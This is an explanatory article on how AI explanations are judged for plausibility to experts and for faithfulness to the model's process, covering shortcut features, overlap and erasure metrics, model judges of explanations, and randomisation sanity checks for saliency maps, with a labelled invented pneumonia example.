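# Explanations of AI decisions that convince experts and match the model's process

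## The two standards and the difference between them

In machine learning, an explanation is an account of how a model reached its output, in terms a person can understand. A developer may use one to find a fault, a doctor may want one to check whether a computer's diagnosis rests on medical evidence, and in some fields, such as consumer credit, the law requires companies to give reasons.

Researchers judge explanations by two main standards. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, often an expert in the field. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes the process that produced the model's output. These definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 opinion piece on natural language processing (NLP), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation can meet one standard and fail the other, and a reader who sees only the explanation cannot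 directly tell whether it is faithful.

### An invented example

An invented classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories, takes the short note that goes with a chest X-ray and outputs the probability that the patient has pneumonia. For the note "Portable film. Cough, fever, crackles", it outputs 0.90. Crackles are popping sounds that a doctor hears in diseased lungs through a stethoscope. A clinician would consider the crackles and fever the most informative part of the note, but the classifier relies mainly on the word "portable".

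A portable film is an X-ray that staff take at the bedside with a mobile machine, typically because the patient is acutely ill and too unstable to go to the radiology department, according to *Enhance Portable Radiograph for Fast and High Accurate COVID-19 Monitoring*. In the invented hospital's records, "portable" therefore often appears with severe illness, and severe illness often appears with pneumonia. The word is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not a reason an expert would accept.

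Real networks have had similar shortcuts available. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. Sorting the films by hospital alone scored 0.861 at separating pneumonia from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network could recognise either hospital from a film more than 99.9% of the time. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how unequal the two hospitals' pneumonia rates were. With a tenfold gap, networks did better on new films from the same two hospitals, but not on films from a third hospital system in Indiana. One would expect this if the networks were partly using the film's origin, though the researchers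 could not rule out other differences between the hospitals.

### Forms of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) represents the scores for an input of n tokens (words or pieces of words) as a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ estimates how much token i mattered to the prediction. The invented note gets five scores if each word counts as one token. Scores for an image form a heat map when drawn over it.

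Methods differ in how they estimate the scores. Some delete or mask each token and measure how much the output changes. Others compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in a token's numerical representation. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple, readable model to the complex model's behaviour on inputs similar to the one being explained. Shapley methods average the difference a token makes to the output across many combinations of the other tokens.

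A rationale is a subset of the input, such as a few highlighted words, given without scores as the reason for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) represents an attribution as a vector φ of d numbers, one for each feature, and a rationale as a set R of positions between 1 and d. The most common way to get R from φ is to keep the k features with the highest scores. Suppose two methods each produce a rationale for the pneumonia note, and Explanation A highlights "fever, crackles" while Explanation B highlights "portable".

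Language models can also explain their own answers in prose, and such an account is called a self-explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) also applies the term to lists of important words and to "what if" statements about how a changed input would change the answer. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer.

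The order in which a model produces its answer and its explanation matters. In Sun's notation, x is the input, ŷ is the answer and z is the explanation. A model that explains afterwards draws ŷ from p(ŷ | x) and then z from p(z | x, ŷ), so the explanation cannot affect the answer. A model that first writes a reasoning trace r draws r from p(r | x) and then ŷ from p(ŷ | x, r), so the answer depends on the trace, at least formally. The trace can still be a justification for an answer that other factors had already determined.

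Explanations also differ in where they come from. A separate method, such as LIME, produces a post-hoc explanation after the model has decided. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a scoring sheet. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for readable models because she considers their explanations more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming this without evidence. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that govern how a network combines information from different words, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

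### What the definitions leave open

Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the explanation. The same explanation may be plausible to a radiologist but not to a patient. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as dependent on users' knowledge and biases, and as something researchers can measure by asking users.

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Researchers instead test faithfulness on the model, for instance by deleting the words an explanation highlights and checking whether the output changes.

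Jacovi and Goldberg also think explanations should not be judged as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to be useful approximates the model and loses information, so for some inputs it will deviate from what the model did. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose grading faithfulness by degree, which may be high for one task or group of inputs and low for another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this view to newer methods that turn a network's internal activity into text.

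A harder problem is that an explanation can be literally accurate and still mislead. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined systems in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input. But the selector can encode the answer in the positions of the words it picks, for example by choosing words early in the text for one label and late for another. To test whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict such systems' decisions from the positions alone. On a news-sorting task with four topics, it succeeded between 35% and 42% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that the predictors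 could have used the positions but does not prove that they did. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that a faithful explanation must also work the way its readers assume it does. Shanklin and colleagues agree on the underlying problem. In their view, faithfulness is a common requirement that nobody has fully specified, which is why two reasonable tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

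### History and rival names

Builders of expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned with hand-written rules, already faced a version of this problem. Some insisted on fidelity and required the program to build its explanation from the same knowledge it used to solve the problem, because prewritten text would stop matching the program as the program changed. Others cared more about the audience. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that Wick and Thompson argued in 1992 that existing explanations suited the systems' engineers rather than their users. They proposed generating explanations by a process separate from the program's own reasoning. Because the process is separate, it can fit the explanation to the reader, but the explanation can also drift from what the program did.

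*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) brought the distinction into current research, using the terms descriptive and persuasive explanations. A descriptive strategy produces the explanation that matches the model as closely as its format allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or patience. Herman worried about studies that score explanations by how users respond. People trust explanations that fit their expectations, so when those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score well because it resembles the user's mistake. Herman suggested separating the two strategies into steps, for example by fitting a full decision tree 40 levels deep and only then cutting it to 10 levels for human readers.

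Under Herman's definitions, an explanation strategy cannot be both fully descriptive and persuasive. Jacovi and Goldberg, who cite Herman, recast the contrast as two independent qualities, so an explanation can have both, one or neither.

Researchers use different names for both standards. Plausibility is also called persuasiveness, as in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), and coherence, as in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022). *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes it as alignment with human expectations, which is easy to confuse with the "aligned" faithfulness of Jacovi and Goldberg's second paper. For faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues write fidelity and Nauta and colleagues write correctness; completeness and descriptive accuracy are also used. Fidelity can also mean, more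 narrowly, the share of a model's decisions that a simpler stand-in model reproduces. "Faithfulness" is the most confusing term. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that in research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, it often means that a text is true to the user's input. A summary can be faithful to a document in that sense even if nobody knows how the model produced it.

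### The four combinations

Adding another, hypothetical classifier to the pneumonia example gives all four combinations. This classifier comes from a hospital that X-rays every patient at the bedside, so "portable" predicts nothing there, and the classifier relies mainly on "fever" and "crackles". It also outputs 0.90 for the note.

| | Explanation A: "fever, crackles" | Explanation B: "portable" |
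|---|---|---|
| Classifier that relies mainly on "portable" | Plausible, unfaithful | Implausible, faithful |
| Classifier that relies mainly on "fever" and "crackles" | Plausible, faithful | Implausible, unfaithful |

Within each column, plausibility stays the same because the same clinician is reading the explanation, but faithfulness reverses because the model has changed. The clinician cannot tell which row applies from the words "fever, crackles" alone.

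Explanation A falsely reassures a doctor about the classifier that relies on "portable". Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in which a language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but the prediction depends on which day of the week the appointment falls on. A doctor who finds the cited reasons sensible may accept the prediction without further checks.

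Explanation B looks wrong to the same doctor, but it is the useful one because it warns that the 0.90 depends more on where the X-ray was taken than on the patient's lungs. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) says that "it is those implausible explanations that are really useful". That is too strong as a general rule, because not everyone who wants an explanation needs to learn about the model, as the doctor does. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a language model for the value of 5!. A faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised the answer, which would teach the student nothing about factorials. The explanation 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 would help whether or not the model computed it that way.

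If the classifier relies on "fever" and "crackles", explanation B meets neither standard. A clinician who sees it may reject a sound prediction because of a fault in the explanation method.

### Correct decisions, true statements and useful explanations

Neither standard concerns whether the decision is right. The patient with the portable film may well have pneumonia. In that case the classifier is right for a bad reason, but explanation B is still faithful and explanation A is still unfaithful. If the patient has heart failure instead, the classifier is wrong, but nothing about the two explanations changes.

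People mix these questions up because they check explanations by eye. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three papers introducing an explanation method supported it only with anecdotal examples. Dembinsky and colleagues explain why checking by eye fails for heat maps. A map can look sensible because the model and the explanation method both work, or because both are flawed and the faults hide each other. It can look strange because either one has failed. A reader who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion only when both work. Explanation A, applied to the classifier that relies on "portable", is an example of two faults hiding each other.

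Factual correctness is separate from both standards. "Fever and crackles are signs of pneumonia" is medically true, but it is a false description of how that classifier works. An explanation could also accurately report that a model treats a dangerous symptom as harmless. Plausibility doesn't guarantee truth either, because language models can produce convincing reasoning that gets the facts wrong, as Agarwal and colleagues note.

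Sun also distinguishes utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

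### The judge and the reoffending score

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an example from the courts. A judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

Suppose the score depends mainly on the defendant's postcode. A faithful explanation would name the postcode, and the judge could decide to disregard the score. An unfaithful explanation that cited the length of the defendant's surname would be absurd and would probably make the judge suspicious. With no explanation, the judge would at least know that the basis of the score was unknown. An unfaithful explanation that cited previous convictions would give the judge none of these reasons for doubt, because judges expect previous convictions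 to matter. It would also mislead the defence lawyer, who would contest the record of convictions instead of the use of the postcode.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this may happen, but they don't report it as a finding about judges. Their argument assumes that the judge takes the explanation as an account of the model's process. Faithfulness would matter less if the judge treated the cited convictions only as a reason to check something in the file.

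In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, while a system designed for plausibility is built to win agreement, even when the decision is wrong. They compare this difference to the one between an innocent mistake and a lie. They want designers to help readers follow the model's steps and to let readers decide whether those steps are plausible. But a model may take too many steps for anyone to follow, and then somebody has to choose what to leave out. Herman had already asked when it becomes unethical to alter an explanation to make it more persuasive, but did not offer a rule.

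## How plausibility to experts is measured

Researchers who test explanations quantitatively measure plausibility more often than any of the other eleven criteria in Nauta and colleagues' review. Of the 312 papers reviewed, 181 included a quantitative evaluation, and 68 of those (37.6%) tested plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), which repeats these counts and argues that plausibility should not be a target at all, distinguishes two ways of measuring it. In the first, experts mark the evidence they would use, and a program calculates how much the explanation overlaps with it. In the second, experts judge the explanation directly. Overlap is more common because researchers can score any number of methods against the same markings.

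### Overlap with an expert's markings

Suppose a clinician reads the invented note "Portable film. Cough, fever, crackles" and marks "cough, fever, crackles" as the evidence for pneumonia. Call the clinician's set of words E and the explanation's set R. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

IoU = |R ∩ E| / |R ∪ E|

Token F1 combines precision and recall. Precision, |R ∩ E| / |R|, is the share of the highlighted words that the clinician also marked. Recall, |R ∩ E| / |E|, is the share of the words the clinician marked that are also highlighted.

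F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Explanation A, "fever, crackles", contains two of the clinician's three words and nothing else. Its IoU is 2/3, or 0.67. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.80. Explanation B, "portable", contains none of the clinician's words, so its IoU and F1 are both 0.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed versions of both measures in *ERASER*, a collection of seven language datasets with rationales marked by people. They count a highlighted passage as a match if its IoU with a marked passage is above 0.5, so explanation A would pass. For methods that score every word instead of selecting a few, they use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the marked words rank above the others and does not depend on a chosen cut-off.

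A rationale is sufficient if it contains enough evidence to reach the decision, and comprehensive if it contains all of the evidence. Which kind experts are asked to mark can change plausibility scores considerably. For a sufficient rationale, a clinician who considers crackles enough for the diagnosis might mark only that word.

| Highlighted words | IoU, clinician marks "cough, fever, crackles" | F1, same markings | IoU, clinician marks only "crackles" | F1, same markings |
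|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "fever, crackles" | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B: "portable" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five words | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

With the shorter marking, explanation A no longer gets above the 0.5 threshold. Against the longer marking, highlighting the whole note scores almost as well as A (last row), so an overlap score on a short text means little unless researchers also report the score of a trivial explanation.

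For images, E is the region that a radiologist outlines, R is the part of the heat map above a chosen intensity, and IoU counts pixels instead of words. The pointing game is a more lenient measure that scores a hit if the hottest pixel of the heat map lies inside the outline. The hit rate is the share of images with a hit.

### Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) used both measures to test seven heat-map methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. A separate group of radiologists outlined the findings on the same X-rays, which showed how well human experts scored against that reference.

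Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the last layers of an image network, generally did best of the seven methods, but its average IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower, and it generally had trouble with findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Good classification did not guarantee a good map. The network detected support devices such as tubes and wires very well (0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), but the hottest pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time.

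The two measures can give conflicting results for the same image. One heat map for fluid around the lung had an IoU of 0.078 but still scored a hit, while a radiologist who outlined another finding with an IoU of 0.682 picked a representative point that missed. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the second group of radiologists on two findings, by 56.1% for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. But its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding, possibly because radiologists agree on where consolidation is but not on where it ends. If so, a low IoU would partly reflect the vagueness of the boundary.

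*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found a similar gap with newly trained networks. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, radiologists' points fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. Grad-CAM's hottest pixel did so 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network, the older type of image model, and 38.1% for a vision transformer. The rate varied widely by condition. For the convolutional network, it was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data, but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi.

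Some studies report much better overlap. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, heat maps on 912 CT images had a mean IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines of tumours and a hit rate of 0.91. This doesn't show that the explanation method was better, because the scans, the disease and the network were all different. Saporta and colleagues also point out that a low score may be due to the network rather than the explanation method.

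### Ratings and comparisons

Overlap also does not measure whether an expert can make sense of the explanation. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had a legal expert judge rationales directly. Their model predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. One expert marked the supporting passages in ten cases. A second expert then saw only the passages selected by the first expert or by one of two automatic methods, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one.

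The rationales from one automatic method failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and those from the other failed on both in seven. The main problem was that the expert could not understand them. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or stopped just before the important word. It is therefore hard to judge the model's reasons from this result, because the model may have used a relevant fact that the method cut in half. The study is also small, with one expert and ten cases, though the expert work cost thousands of euros. Four legal experts had worked through twelve pilot decisions to settle the criteria.

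Medical studies more often use rating scales. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, participants rated heat maps from 1 to 5 for usefulness and other qualities. Twenty gave Grad-CAM a score of three or more and six gave it less. The researchers described the twenty as positive, although three is the middle of the scale. Clinicians who reviewed 100 heat maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, gave them a mean plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the score doesn't show whether heat maps for wrong predictions would have looked as plausible.

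Raters also use scales differently. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that the scores physicians gave to language models' clinical reasoning varied significantly between physicians and between cases. Pairwise choice avoids part of this problem. The rater picks the better of two explanations of the same decision, so it doesn't matter whether that rater is generous or strict. But an explanation can be preferred in every comparison and still be poor. Raters can still disagree, too. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four clinicians compared pairs of explanations of a time-series model and agreed on individual items little more than would be expected by chance.

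Blinding means hiding from raters where an explanation came from, so that they don't favour a human author or the researchers' own method. It works only if the explanations look alike. In the study by Namazov and colleagues, the human expert tended to select whole paragraphs while the methods produced fragments, so a rater could probably have guessed which was which.

Knowing the outcome can also influence which passages an expert marks. The expert who marked passages for Namazov and colleagues knew that the court had found a violation and looked for evidence of one. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, considered this a source of bias, since an expert might not have reached the court's conclusion. They asked two specialists in human rights law to predict the outcome themselves and mark the passages they based their prediction on.

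### Language models as stand-in judges

Because experts are expensive, researchers increasingly ask language models to do the rating. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a clinician's evaluation at $9.17 per response, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive of their five model judges. A model can replace an expert only if it gives the rating the expert would have given.

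Studies usually report agreement between two raters as Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Namazov and colleagues had three open models judge their 30 sets of legal highlights. Without examples to learn from, the best model, Llama 3.1, reached a kappa of 0.40 with the legal expert on whether the highlights were sufficient and 0.29 on whether they supported a violation. Gemma 2 scored below zero on both. Because there were so few items, the 95% interval for the best result was wide, from 0.05 to 0.71.

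Few studies have directly tested whether models can replace experts as judges of explanations. Most of the medical evidence concerns answers to clinical questions, and judging those is a related but different task. Williams and colleagues compared model judges, all released in 2025, with six clinicians who rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave ratings equivalent to the clinicians' on four of eleven criteria, and a weighted combination of judges did so on five. The models agreed with each other more than with the clinicians. Average kappa was 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a model and a clinician.

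Three of the five models favoured longer answers much more strongly than the clinicians did, so a written explanation could gain points just by being long. The clinicians preferred answers written by other clinicians, though those answers may simply have been better. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) found that model judges agreed moderately well with clinicians on whether an answer gave specific times and ages, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.39, but hardly at all on whether it was complete, at about 0.12. A judge can find times and ages by reading the answer, but has to know what should be there to notice an omission. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, adds that a judge from the same model family as the system it rates may share its blind spots.

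Other studies report much better agreement. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a model and physicians classified patient questions about surgery the same way 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). They worked from the same four defined categories, which leaves less room for opinion than asking whether an explanation is convincing. *ClinDEF* (2025) is closer to the present subject because its judges scored the quality of diagnostic reasoning. It collected scores from five models, dropped the highest and lowest, and averaged the rest. The averages correlated at 0.80 to 0.87 with the scores of three experts. This does not show that the scores themselves were right, because a judge that scored every answer one point too high would still have a perfect correlation.

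Researchers can't apply a standard correction to model judges' ratings, because the direction of the difference from clinicians' ratings varies between studies. The model jury in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) scored clinical safety almost a full point lower than clinicians did. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians, and adding judges did not bring the ratings closer to the clinicians'. A research team that wants to use a model judge to rate explanations therefore has to check it against its own experts on its own task.

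### Disagreement among experts

That check assumes that the experts agree, but they often do not. Two lawyers working with Xu and colleagues marked the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, separately for each article of the convention the applicant said the state had violated. Across the resulting 76 pairs of markings, the average kappa was 0.24, ranging from slightly below zero to 0.56. DeYoung and colleagues had found kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 on everyday tasks such as judging film reviews and checking facts. The same team also hired doctors to mark evidence in reports of clinical trials and expected them to agree because of their expertise, but did not have two doctors mark the same report.

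Part of the lawyers' disagreement came from the task. Agreement was much lower for the right to a fair trial, an article with many parts, because nobody had told the lawyers which part was at issue. It was also lower for secondary complaints that the court's database had left out, and for cases with long statements of facts. Better instructions could reduce the disagreement.

The lawyers agreed more about which passages were relevant when they predicted different outcomes than when they predicted the same one. According to their feedback, they may have picked the same facts but interpreted them differently. An overlap score would count these markings as agreement about the reasons, even though one lawyer thought the facts showed a violation and the other did not.

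Xu and colleagues also compared the lawyers' markings with the words that mattered most to six prediction models. Kappa was low, between 0.09 and 0.12, but it was only 0.24 between the lawyers themselves. If researchers had used one lawyer's markings as the reference, the other's would also have scored poorly. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object to single references because they reduce several valid ways of explaining a decision to one.

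Researchers can at least report how well experts match each other, as Saporta and colleagues did, and treat that as the realistic ceiling. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) did this with eye movements instead of outlines. On one correlation measure, radiologists' gaze scored 0.632 against their colleagues' gaze, while the best heat map scored 0.437 against radiologists' gaze. But much of the agreement between radiologists came from their shared habit of looking towards the middle of the film. Each radiologist's gaze was only slightly more similar to the other radiologists' gaze than to that general pattern.

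Lay raters are easier to find than experts, but using them measures plausibility to laypeople instead of experts. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a medical explanation full of technical terms may impress a layperson even when a doctor can see that its reasoning is wrong. Laypeople and experts also differ in the form of explanation they prefer. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study in which people standing in for patients were significantly more satisfied with "what if" explanations than physicians were.

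### The reference describes the task

Even if the experts all agreed, IoU and F1 would still be limited because their formulas include nothing about the model. Explanation A therefore gets the same F1 of 0.80 for both of the invented pneumonia classifiers.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested an "explanation" that contained no information about any classifier or about the patient in question. The task was to locate a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The researchers averaged the existing outlines from their training and validation films into one map and used it for every new film. The map had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.142, as good as or better than most of the heat-map methods, whose scores ranged from 0.024 to 0.224. It scored well because a pneumothorax tends to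 appear in similar places.

A plausible heat map might still be a useful sign that a prediction is correct, whatever it reveals about the model's process. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly the heat map concentrates on the chest rather than the rest of the film, a rough measure of plausibility that needs no expert markings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, its score for separating correct from false alarms at the hospital that supplied the training data was 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer. The networks' own confidence did better, at 0.646 and 0.660. In Hanoi the measure became informative for the convolutional network, at 0.618, but confidence was still better, at 0.685. Combining the two with weights set at the training hospital made error detection in Hanoi worse, because heat maps concentrated on the chest had accompanied wrong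 predictions slightly more often at the training hospital but accompanied correct ones more often in Hanoi.

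## How faithfulness to the model is tested

Tests of faithfulness have to use the model itself, which overlap scores leave out. Jacovi and Goldberg add the stricter rule that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in the test. A clinician who calls "fever, crackles" a good explanation is judging whether it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg would also exclude labels that people supply, including the correct answers. An explanation can faithfully describe how a classifier wrongly predicted pneumonia, but a test that rewarded explanations for pointing to the right answer would penalise it.

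The rule also excludes tests of how well people perform with the system's help. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, whose random highlights help its users, would pass such a test. Better performance shows only that the explanations tend to look more convincing when the model is right, and even a weak tendency will help users. If doctors made fewer errors with heat maps than without them, that would show that the maps were useful, but not that they were faithful.

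### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers cannot directly compare an explanation with a model's "reasoning process" because nobody has an independent description of that process. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on three assumptions, which they describe but do not endorse.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, researchers can call an explanation method unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. They can also reject an explanation that makes its own predictions, such as a small decision tree, if those predictions differ from the model's.

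This assumption is doubtful for neural networks. *Signal or noise?* trained networks to classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), using the same data and varying only the random seed. All of them performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. For recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter, it was 0.57. Under the model assumption, these low correlations would count against the attribution methods. But training from different starting points can also produce networks that work differently inside yet perform equally well, as the study acknowledges, and faithful maps of such networks should differ.

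The prediction assumption states that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method fails if its explanation changes greatly between two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs. One test adds the same constant to every input and checks whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. Such tests are hard to apply to text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. They also make faithfulness easier to refute than to prove, since one counterexample is enough to refute it, but a proof would have to cover a vast number of inputs.

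The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It allows researchers to treat a heat map as a claim about the model and to check it by deleting parts of the input. The assumption fails when the effect of one word depends on another, as with "no" and "fever" in "no fever".

### Erasing words

The most widely adopted test of faithfulness, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026), is to remove the features that an explanation identifies as important and see whether the model's performance drops. DeYoung and colleagues turned this into two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The names resemble those of the two kinds of rationale that experts can mark, but here they refer to quantities measured on the model.

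Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for input x. Let R be the highlighted words and x \ R the input without them.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ R)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(R)

If comprehensiveness is high, the model's output depended on the highlighted words. A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because it means that those words alone come closer to reproducing the output. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident without the highlighted words.

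The classifier that relies mainly on "portable" output 0.90 for the invented pneumonia note. Running the classifier four more times on altered versions of the note gives the scores for both explanations.

| Explanation | Output without the highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Output with only the highlighted words | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "fever, crackles" | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
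| B: "portable" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Explanation B is better on both measures, although A ranked higher on plausibility, with an F1 of 0.80 to B's 0.

For methods that score every word, researchers have to decide how many of the top words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues suggest using the average length of the rationales people marked in each dataset, but this makes the test depend partly on human judgment. They also average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which avoids that dependence. Other details vary between studies. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) masks words instead of deleting them and measures the change in log probability.

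DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients, LIME and random scores. LIME's rationales were more comprehensive than those from attention weights on all seven datasets, but attention weights matched people's markings better on five of them. The gap was widest on reports of clinical trials, where attention weights scored 0.506 for agreement with the marked evidence and the other methods scored no more than 0.016. The comprehensiveness of attention weights on these reports was −0.002, about the same as for random scores (−0.001). But the model was poor at this task, so it may not have been using much of the evidence. LIME also has an advantage in this comparison because it computes its scores by altering the input and observing the output, much as the test does.

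### Comparing a surrogate with the model

Researchers measure fidelity in its narrower sense by running the model and a simpler stand-in, called a surrogate, on the same inputs and counting how often their decisions match.

Suppose the surrogate for the pneumonia classifier is the rule "predict pneumonia if the note mentions fever or crackles". In the invented hospital, patients who need a portable film are usually very ill, so their notes tend to mention these signs. The rule might match the classifier on 93 of 100 notes, a fidelity of 93%, although it leaves out the word the classifier mainly relies on. Notes that contain either the signs or that word, but not both, would reveal the difference between the rule and the classifier. One example is the note of a feverish patient who walked to the radiology department. A fidelity score therefore depends heavily on which inputs the researchers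 choose.

Attribution scores can also serve as predictions. If φ lists the scores and I is a change to the input, the scores predict that the output will change by φ·I. A measure called infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues analyse, averages the squared error of this prediction over many random changes. Here s is the model's output:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

A simpler check compares the sum of the scores with the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a reference input, such as a blank image. Some methods make the two equal by construction, a property called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these methods pass the check trivially.

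### Randomising the model

A faithful explanation of a model should change if researchers destroy what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test heat maps. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step they made a new heat map and measured its similarity to the original. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the rest intact.

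Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed as more of the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network was random. So did a combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. In its explanation of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the model's layers. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, were scrambled almost at once, a change that someone looking only at the picture would have missed.

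Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the true diagnoses, those explanations could not be explaining the relationship between scans and diagnoses. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant after training on shuffled labels. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

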